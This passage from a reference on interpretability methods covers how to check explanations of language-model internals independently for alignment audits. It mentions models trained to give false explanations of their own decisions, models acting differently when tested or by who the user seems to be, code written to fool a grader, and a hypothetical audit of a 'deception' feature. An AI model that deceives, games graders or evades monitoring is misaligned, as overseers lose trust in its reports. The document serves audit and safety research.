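Researchers can check an explanation against the truth when they have trained the model to follow a rule they chose. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each rule was a randomly generated decision tree that used one to four of the input's ten fields. For example, a model might violate a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

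A third of the models learned to explain their decisions faithfully. Another third learned to give a confident but false explanation that cited none of the right fields, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions. The models that gave false explanations still made correct decisions, so a reader who checked only their decisions would have no reason to doubt them.

GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with a model's answers, sometimes with extra information, and proposed a rule to explain the answers. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict the model's answers to 90 new inputs. The score is the percentage of correct predictions.

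| Extra information | No trained explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Autoencoder features with their labels | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients measure how much a small change in each field would affect the decision, and relevance patching is a related method. Both methods helped whether or not the model explained itself. But when explanations were faithful, asking the model worked better than any internal tool. In an experiment that used only faithful models and never asked them, an internal tool could have been credited with finding something that the model would have disclosed if asked. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder.

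The autoencoder features came with automatically written labels, the kind of explanation that the standard loop produces, and gave no benefit. According to Zhong and colleagues, most of the tools mainly picked up which fields were in the input and their values, while gradients picked up which fields affected the decision. The features may also have failed to help because they came from existing autoencoders for Gemma 2, made without the planted rules.

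Even the best tool's advantage is modest. A simple program that took a majority vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three conditions, without using the model's internals. It was helped by a design that assumed, correctly, that the rule was a decision tree. With misleading models, it scored within 0.2 points of relevance patching, so GPT-5.1 could have got more from the examples alone.

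A test like this removes most sources of circularity. The score depends on the model's answers, the explanation doesn't influence which inputs the test uses, and the explainer can't remember the rule, because a program generated it at random. But the researchers still choose the range of inputs, so a rule that predicts well on their format might fail on another.

### Circuits built from known programs

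*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* similarly tests explanations of individual components. Its 84 small models began as short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting. A compiler turned each program into a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and further training gave the weights a more natural distribution while preserving each component's function. One model calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", using one component to mark each "x" and another to average the marks.

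An agent receives the list of relevant components and a few inputs and outputs. For each component, it looks at the activations, proposes a role, and tests the proposal by altering the component. If the evidence contradicts the proposal, it tries another. Finally, it gives each of the 163 components one of five role labels, describes them in words, and states what the whole model does.

| Agent (all scores out of 1) | Role labels | Descriptions of components | Descriptions of the whole task | Code that ran without error |
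|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The role-label scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components have the same role, so an agent that always gave that label would score 0.44. The stronger models usually based their first hypotheses on what they had observed. They more often went wrong when testing those hypotheses, because their plans were incomplete, their code was faulty or they left hypotheses unresolved. Newer models may do better, but these results show that an agent checking its own explanations can propose a reasonable one and then fail to test it properly.

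Checking a role label requires no judge, but language models graded the written descriptions. Two people also graded a sample of 17 components, each described by all four agents, and the models agreed with them substantially (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judges were given the correct description, so their task was much easier than scoring an explanation of a feature nobody understands.

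### Do planted rules resemble learned ones?

Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that does poorly on a simple planted rule is unlikely to work in a real audit, so their negative results are informative even if language models don't normally store their policies as decision trees.

An interpretability tool could do worse on a rule planted in a model through brief extra training than on behaviour the model learned from vast amounts of text. The extra training may add the rule without creating a distinct feature for it, while the natural behaviour may have clearer features.

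Success on a planted answer also may not carry over to real activations. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and tried to recover the features with four autoencoder designs. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of them, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% in an easier version where the features were equally common. But on real activations, TopK was no better than the others at outperforming its random baselines, so its success seems to have depended on the artificial set-up.

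The circuits built from programs are also simple, with about two components on average, and their training discourages other parts of the model from contributing. Trained language models often have several pathways that can each produce the same output, and incompatible explanations are hardest to tell apart in those cases.

The circuit benchmark includes one test on a naturally trained model. It covers the ten-component circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. These results are encouraging, but other researchers had already published an analysis of the circuit, so parts of the agents' explanations may have come from their training data.

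### Predictions about the model's behaviour

Nobody knows the true explanation of a model's natural behaviour, but researchers can still check what a proposed explanation predicts. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE to do this automatically. It collects 30 responses from a model to each prompt in a set, and a second model, the investigator, reads them and picks out unexpected behaviour. The investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. Each time, it edits the prompt, collects new responses, and measures how much the frequency of the behaviour changes.

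In one case, Google's Gemma made a coding error, apparently because of a function's misleading parameter names. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters will prevent the error. If the error remains as common after the change, the explanation is wrong. The researchers treat only the measured results as ground truth, because they expect many of the investigator's explanations to be incomplete or partly wrong.

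They used these results to evaluate three tools that read a model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations) and a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in English). Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, it could also use one of the tools up to five times.

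Overall, none of the tools improved the predicting model's predictions. This held for two subject models, three families of predicting models, and several attempts to make the tools more useful. The natural-language autoencoder did help in the coding example, where its output indicated that the subject model was probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum. In other cases, the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predicting model. Their output usually described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

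Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing exercises with fine-tuned models. The comparison isn't exact, because those exercises had different goals, but it is another reason to doubt that success with planted behaviour carries over to natural behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, point out that the company's safety reports apply similar tools to more sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may have clearer representations. The reports also often make claims about what a model believed. But a statement like "the model viewed the permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it not held that view, which is a prediction about behaviour. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive for now.

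A model still chooses which behaviours to study and which edits to try. If its hypothesis is that a chatbot refuses a request because the request names a chemical, it may only test edits that remove the name, and miss that the chatbot also refuses requests about locks. The samples are small too. If a behaviour occurs half the time with both prompts, two sets of 30 responses will often differ by 10 percentage points or more by chance. A person or program still has to judge whether each response shows the behaviour, which is easy for a coding error but harder for a cautious tone.

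The table compares how the tests deal with the four routes by which a check can become circular.

| Route | Shuffled explanations and random models | Planted rules | Prompt edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Expose examples that are too easy for any explanation, but not examples that all share the explainer's mistake | Removed for the answers, though researchers choose the inputs | Remains in the choice of behaviours and edits |
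| Wording of the explanation | Remains if the wording selected the examples | Removed if the inputs are random | Remains, since the explanation suggests the edits |
| Judge | Expose a judge who accepts everything, but not one who shares the explainer's reading | Removed if the score is the accuracy of predictions | Remains if a model decides whether the behaviour occurred |
| Shared training | Remains | Removed if the rules are random | Can influence the choice of edits but not the model's response |

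### A check has to be able to refute the explanation

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a check is independent only if it could show that the explanation is false. They criticize the natural-language autoencoder, one of the tools in the CHIVE study. One copy of a model describes an activation in English, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

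The check scores a description of an activation by how well the activation can be reconstructed from it. A description might say that the activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the second is a claim about what it does. The second part could be false without lowering the score, as long as its wording leads to a similar reconstruction. The check therefore tests whether the description picks out the right activation, but not whether its explanation of that activation is correct.

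Anthropic's own tests of the tool give some support to this argument. Removing a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But false claims on a related subject also helped more than unrelated ones, as they would if the score rewarded closeness rather than truth. All of the claims were about the text the model had read, so the experiment did not directly test claims about what an activation does.

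Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers suspected that one of the model's features represented Texas. They replaced it with a feature for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed to Sacramento.

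Testing a shuffled explanation or a random model can show that a high score is not good evidence, but it rarely refutes a particular explanation. Planting a rule in a model can refute an explanation outright, but only when somebody knows the rule. Šekrst and Geld stress that a deployed model suspected of a hidden aim has no known rule to check an explanation against. Editing prompts can refute an explanation of natural behaviour if the explanation makes a definite prediction.

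A check must be able to fail, but that alone doesn't make it independent. A set of stock refusals that contain apologies can refute some wrong explanations, but not one that says a feature responds to refusals when it actually responds to apologies. A useful check must be likely to fail when an explanation contains a mistake that the explainer is likely to make.

Šekrst and Geld give an example of this when they discuss whether models know they are being tested. Anthropic's researchers made prompts more realistic and altered the model's activations, and the tool's reports of test awareness rose and fell as expected. This confirms that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use. But a feature responding to artificial wording would have behaved the same way, so these changes could not show whether the model believed it was in a test.

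### A control that matches everything but the cause

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a stricter comparison to test whether a language model that explains an answer uses the information that led to the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This sentence made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Yet three of the four models in the study mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of their explanations.

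A model might still use the expert's opinion internally without mentioning it. To find out, Eftekharizadeh changed activations while the models were explaining their answers and measured the effect on their output. The evidence for a particular cause is

specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of a matched control

The control should be as similar as possible to the real intervention but contain no information about the suspected cause. For example, if the intervention copies in activations from a run where the expert chose option B, the control copies them from a run where the expert chose option C.

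In the most striking case, a direction in the activations predicted the expert's choice with an R² of 0.95, and changing it affected the output more than changing a random direction with similar geometry. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels for which option the expert had chosen and fitted another direction by the same procedure. This second direction should contain no information about the expert's choice, but changing it produced 61% to 76% of the first direction's effect.

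None of the interventions in the three main models passed its matched control. The paper concludes only that the interventions did not show that the models use the expert's opinion when explaining themselves, since the models might use it in a way the interventions missed. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control interventions differed in size. The comparison also changed both which option the expert chose and whether that option was the model's answer.

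The same idea would strengthen the other tests. *Pando* could give GPT-5.1 a tool's output from a model with a different rule, to see how much its predictions change just from having extra information. For the coding error in the CHIVE study, a matched edit would rename something in the code other than the misleading parameters. If that also removed the error, the parameter names would no longer be a convincing explanation.

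Matched controls have the same weakness as the fourth model's result. If every refusal in a set of examples includes an apology, scrambling the "refusal" labels also removes their correlation with apologies. A direction that represents apologies will then outperform one derived from the scrambled labels, and the researcher will mistake it for a refusal direction.

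## Criteria for independent validation in alignment audits

An auditor with no ties to an AI developer can still run a circular check. Suppose an outside firm wants to know whether a feature represents refusals. The developer supplies its explanation of the feature, along with a thousand refusals written by its language model and a second model to score the result. If the explanation is wrong because the developer's models mistake apologies for refusals, the test will repeat the error even if the firm reports its findings accurately.

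A developer's own employee could get independent evidence by drawing a random sample of text and having people label it, since the explainer model's mistakes would not affect the sample or the labels. The developer might then decline to publish a bad result. An independent auditor is more likely to publish a failed test, but a wrong explanation is likely to fail only when the evidence is independent.

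### What current rules and commitments require

The main US commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), which President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. The companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Because the external auditor's task is to assess the controls, it would check claims about a model's internals only if the controls depend on them.

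In December, the White House announced the first deadlines (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

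The accord also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor and what independence requires, which Desai (2026) criticises in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in rules that favour accredited assessors. The gap is real, though, and others have started to fill it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, adds that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.

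Conditions like these protect the auditor's judgement, but an auditor who meets them may still have to rely on the developer's evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. All three are from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. The reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight and expected different terms in future.

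Anthropic has since given a METR team access similar to an employee's. Such access helps auditors more than readers, who may not see the same evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

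OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four outside organisations with which the company has agreements. Depending on the assessment, they may use OpenAI's model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, and training and evaluation data, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). One of the four, the nonprofit lab Transluce, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Examining the evaluations is closer to auditing the evidence than accepting their results would be.

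The interpretability company Goodfire will analyse the models' internals with its own software, which makes it less dependent on OpenAI's tools. But if Goodfire's software both wrote and scored the explanations, the check could be circular even if OpenAI had no part in it. Mowshowitz also thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

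Banking has a longer history of checking models. US regulators issued guidance known as SR 11-7 in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). A law firm's summary, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026), describes the new version as more flexible. The revised guidance keeps "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to stay objective, and have the standing to get things changed.

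Two points in the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* apply well to interpretability. The regulators consider the rigour of a review more important than the reviewers' position in the organisation. They also warn that shared data, assumptions or methods can make several models go wrong at once. The guidance is a useful precedent for alignment audits but does not bind them, because it is unenforceable, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative AI.

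### Eight criteria

The criteria in this table are this reference's proposal, not an existing standard. Auditors should meet all eight before calling a finding about a model's internals independently validated.

| | Criterion | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record the origin of every supplier, labeller and scorer | One system, or several related ones, fills more than one role and nobody notices |
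| 2 | Fix the test before seeing the results | The auditor settles on the threshold or score that happens to favour the explanation |
| 3 | Draw part of the sample without using the explanation | Every example fits the explanation because the explanation selected it |
| 4 | Repeat the test with a different kind of supplier and report the spread | One supplier's habits look like a property of the feature |
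| 5 | Report null controls and the best explanation-free rule | An explanation gets credit for a score that almost anything would earn |
| 6 | Have people label a subset without seeing the activations | Models with the same misreading confirm each other |
| 7 | Test a prediction about behaviour | A feature that merely accompanies a behaviour passes for its cause |
| 8 | Limit the claim to the inputs tested | Readers rely on the finding in situations that nobody tested |

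The record of origin should include the collection, search system or model that each example came from, the query or prompt used, and any examples the auditor discarded. For labellers and scorers, it should include the version, the instructions and any known connection to the explainer. Auditors often cannot find out whether two models share training data. In that case, they should enter "unknown" and not count the models as independent.

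Fixing the test means writing down the definition of the concept, the activation level that counts as active, the sample size, the score and the pass mark. The definition should cover borderline cases, such as whether "I'd rather not, but here it is" counts as a refusal. Leaving these choices open can let a wrong explanation pass. If a wrong explanation has a 5% chance of passing any one version of a test, and an auditor tries ten versions with independent results, it has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of passing at least one. Auditors can still explore the data, but they should test what they find on fresh examples, as Chen did with the fewer-marks rule.

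A limited claim states the model version, the kinds of input, the languages and the threshold. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, similarly argues that a strong audit makes clear which questions it left out and how its data or sampling may fall short. But a narrow scope can make an audit pointless. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on auditing AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

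### Sampling without the explanation

In the earlier search example, a feature that responds to one stock phrase was active on 90% of the top 50 results for refusals but only 20% of all refusals. A fairly small random sample of refusals would have shown the difference.

The collection holds a million documents, and 1% of them are refusals. If an auditor draws 2,000 documents at random, about 20 should be refusals, though the number will usually be from 12 to 29. Suppose people read all 2,000 and find 20 refusals, and the feature is active on 4 of those 20. The estimated share of refusals on which the feature is active is then 4/20, or 20%.

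The 95% interval runs from about 6% to 44%. At a true rate of 6%, a sample of 20 would contain 4 or more active refusals only about 2.5% of the time, and at 44% it would contain 4 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. This is too imprecise for many purposes, but it easily rules out 90%. If the feature were active on 90% of refusals, the chance of such a low result would be

P(4 or fewer of 20) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 4

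where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k refusals from 20. The total is less than one in a trillion. To estimate the rate to within about 5 percentage points, the auditor would need around 250 refusals and therefore about 25,000 random documents.

The way an auditor samples documents determines which mistakes a test can find. An auditor who samples documents that activate the feature and checks whether they are refusals can find false alarms, such as an apology for a late reply. To find misses, such as a curt "No", the auditor has to sample refusals and check whether the feature is active on them. In the stock-phrase example, all 2,000 documents that activate the feature are refusals, so the auditor could read every one without finding a mistake. The mistakes are the 8,000 refusals on which the feature is inactive.

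Sampling from both active and inactive documents can find both kinds of mistake, but then the auditor has to weight the results. The weight of a document is the number of documents it stands for:

weight = documents in the group / documents read from the group

Suppose the auditor runs the whole collection through the subject model and then reads about 2,200 documents, with these results:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
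|---|---|---|
| Documents in the collection | 2,000 | 998,000 |
| Documents read | 200 | 1,996 |
| Weight of each document | 10 | 500 |
| Refusals found | 200 | 16 |
| Refusals they stand for | 2,000 | 8,000 |

Without weights, the feature seems to be active on 200 of 216 refusals, or 93%. With weights, it is active on 2,000 of 10,000, or 20%. The auditor read a tenth of the active documents but only one in 500 of the inactive ones, so the unweighted figure greatly undercounts refusals where the feature is inactive. The weighted estimate's interval, roughly 13% to 30%, is also narrower than the simple random sample's, and it requires only about 10% more reading.

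Weighting also makes it safe to use a search system. The auditor can search for refusals, read many of the top results, and read a smaller random sample of everything else. The weighted estimate will have no systematic bias as long as every document had a known, nonzero chance of selection, but it can be very unstable. If the auditor reads 1,000 of 980,000 documents outside the search results, each refusal found among them counts as 980, so one doubtful label could change the conclusion.

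In Krywko's article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that reviewing random interactions does not let auditors anticipate problems that have yet to occur. The criterion therefore requires only part of the sample to be random, so that auditors can add deliberately difficult examples. They should report the two parts separately, because the success rate on hand-picked difficult examples does not estimate the rate in real use.

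### Choosing suppliers, labellers and predictions

A second source of test data is most useful if its errors are likely to differ from those of the first. Two image generators trained on similar pictures are a poor choice, as are two language models that open refusals with an apology. Better pairings combine generated passages with passages from real conversations, or search results with examples written by people who have not seen the explanation.

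The auditor should report the explanation's score on each supplier's examples, not just the average. If an explanation is right on 90% of one supplier's examples and 20% of another's, the 55% average describes neither result. The gap may mean that the explanation is wrong, or that the feature behaves differently in the two settings. If the claim is about real use, the examples closest to real use should count most.

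Alongside the main score, auditors should report scores for null controls, such as shuffled explanations and random models, and for the best rule that does not use the explanation. An auditor who reports a score of 0.84 should also report whether a shuffled explanation gets 0.50 or 0.80 on the same examples. Where possible, the auditor should add a matched control.

The people who label examples should each work alone, using the written definition. They should not see the activations or the models' labels, because either could influence their judgment. For example, someone who knows that the feature is active on a borderline passage may be more inclined to call it a refusal. Their sample has to include passages on which all the models agreed. If people check 200 of these at random and find no mistakes, the auditor can be 95% confident that the models are all wrong on fewer than about 1.5%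 of such passages. If the labelers often disagree, the definition is probably too vague for any score to mean much.

The auditor should choose a behavioural test for which rival explanations make different predictions. If a feature represents refusing, reducing its activation should make the chatbot comply more often. If the feature represents apologising, the same reduction should only make the refusals blunter. The test also needs enough runs. If the true refusal rate falls from 50% to 30%, the auditor needs about 90 runs with the reduced activation and 90 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

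### An invented audit of a "deception" feature

In a hypothetical audit, an outside firm reports that one feature of a chatbot represents deception. The feature was active in 94 of 100 staged scenarios in which the chatbot deceived someone, and in none of 100 ordinary conversations. It was active in only 1,000 of a million logged conversations, so the firm concludes that the chatbot rarely deceives its users.

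The record of origin raises the first doubt. Although the firm has no financial ties to the developer, the developer's language model wrote the explanation, wrote the test scenarios, and decided which replies were deceptive.

The firm therefore plans a new test. It defines a deceptive reply as one that misleads the user by contradicting what the chatbot had just read or written in its working notes. This definition excludes honest mistakes. The explanation will pass if the feature is active in at least 80% of deceptive replies from each supplier and in at most 10% of honest replies to staged scenarios.

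To check the feature in real use, people read 200 of the 1,000 logged conversations in which it was active and find deception in 12. Most of the others involve users testing the chatbot with riddles and made-up emergencies. People also read 2,000 of the 999,000 conversations in which the feature was inactive and find deception in 3.

Each of the 12 deceptive conversations with the feature active represents 5 in the log, and each of the 3 with it inactive represents about 500, so the log contains roughly 60 + 1,500 = 1,560 deceptive conversations. The feature is active in about 4% of them. This estimate is rough, but the share is only about 25% even at the most favourable ends of both groups' 95% intervals. The chatbot seems to deceive users in only about 1.6 of every 1,000 conversations, but the feature misses nearly all of those cases.

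The firm then tries a second supplier. Its staff write scenarios based on reports of real incidents and collect 50 deceptive replies, and the feature is active in 27 of them. As a matched control, the developer's model writes 100 more scenarios in its usual style but gives the chatbot no reason to deceive anyone. The chatbot answers honestly, but the feature is active in 88 of the 100 scenarios.

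| Type of conversation | Share in which the feature is active |
|---|---|
| Staged by the developer's model; chatbot deceives | 94% |
| Staged by the developer's model; chatbot is honest | 88% |
| Staged by people; chatbot deceives | 54% |
| Real use; chatbot deceives | About 4% |

The original test was also too easy, because the staged scenarios began with long instructions and the ordinary conversations did not. A rule based only on the length of the instructions has a balanced accuracy of 0.975 on the original examples, slightly better than the feature's 0.97.

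Next, people who cannot see the activations read the 100 replies that the developer's model had called deceptive. They agree that 81 are deceptive and classify the other 19 as honest mistakes. The feature is active in 76 of the 81 and 18 of the 19, so it does not distinguish deception from error in these scenarios either.

Finally, the firm tests whether reducing the feature's activation makes the chatbot deceive less, as it should if the feature represents deception and contributes to it. In new scenarios, with 200 runs of each version, deception instead rises from 50% to 64%. Reducing an unrelated feature of similar strength gives a rate of 51%. This result fits the explanation "this is a test" better, and it matches the effect that Hobbhahn reported when researchers suppressed test awareness in real models. A developer who trusted the original label might have suppressed the feature to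 reduce deception and increased it instead.

The firm can still report that, in this version of the chatbot, the feature is usually active in scenarios written by the developer's model, whether or not the chatbot deceives anyone. But it should withdraw the label "deception" and not treat the feature's inactivity in real conversations as evidence of honesty.

### Cost, access and rare behaviour

Reading the documents takes the most time. At 30 seconds per document, one person needs about 17 hours to label 2,000 documents, and long conversations take much longer. If only one document in 10,000 shows the behaviour, the auditor needs about 200,000 random documents to find 20 examples, which would take nearly 1,700 hours. Auditors can't do this for every feature in a 100,000-feature autoencoder.

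Auditors don't need to apply all eight criteria to every feature, because most features will never affect a decision. In banking, the Federal Reserve and other regulators expect more rigorous testing of models that matter more to the business. Auditors could likewise apply all eight only to findings that a decision depends on, such as a claim that a model is safe to release because a deception feature stayed inactive.

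Access may be a harder problem than cost. Sampling from real use requires user conversations, which are private and among the developer's most closely guarded data. Auditors could ask the developer to fix a numbered list of conversations, then draw random numbers to decide which ones to read. This prevents the developer from picking favourable examples, though it could still leave some conversations off the list. If privacy rules allow only the developer's employees to read the conversations, those employees can label them without seeing the activations, and the auditor should record who did the labelling.

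Current arrangements may not give auditors the access that independent validation requires. OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But at least one participant can disclose what it was unable to do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. An interpretability auditor could likewise disclose which records of training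 data were missing.

Sampling from real use is worth some effort, because a model may behave differently with an auditor than with other people. Krywko reports that Transluce found models changed their behaviour depending on who the user seemed to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Diakopoulos considers data donated by real users more realistic than data from simulated ones, at least for studying online feeds.

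Auditors can't get enough natural examples of some behaviours, however much access they have. A model may never have tried to sabotage its own monitoring, for example, so an auditor who wants to study this has to stage it. The finding will then apply only to staged scenarios, and the auditor can't estimate how often the feature being tested would miss the behaviour in real use.

A screening test that sorts thousands of features into those worth studying and those to set aside can omit the second supplier, the human labels and the test of behaviour. It should keep the other five criteria, which a program can mostly carry out. A language model can label the random part of the sample, and one set of shuffled explanations can serve as the null control.

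Features that pass this test are candidates for a full audit, but they have not been independently validated. The screening will reject some useful features because of a badly worded explanation or an unlucky sample. Auditors should therefore examine a small random selection of the rejected features more closely, since nobody else is likely to.
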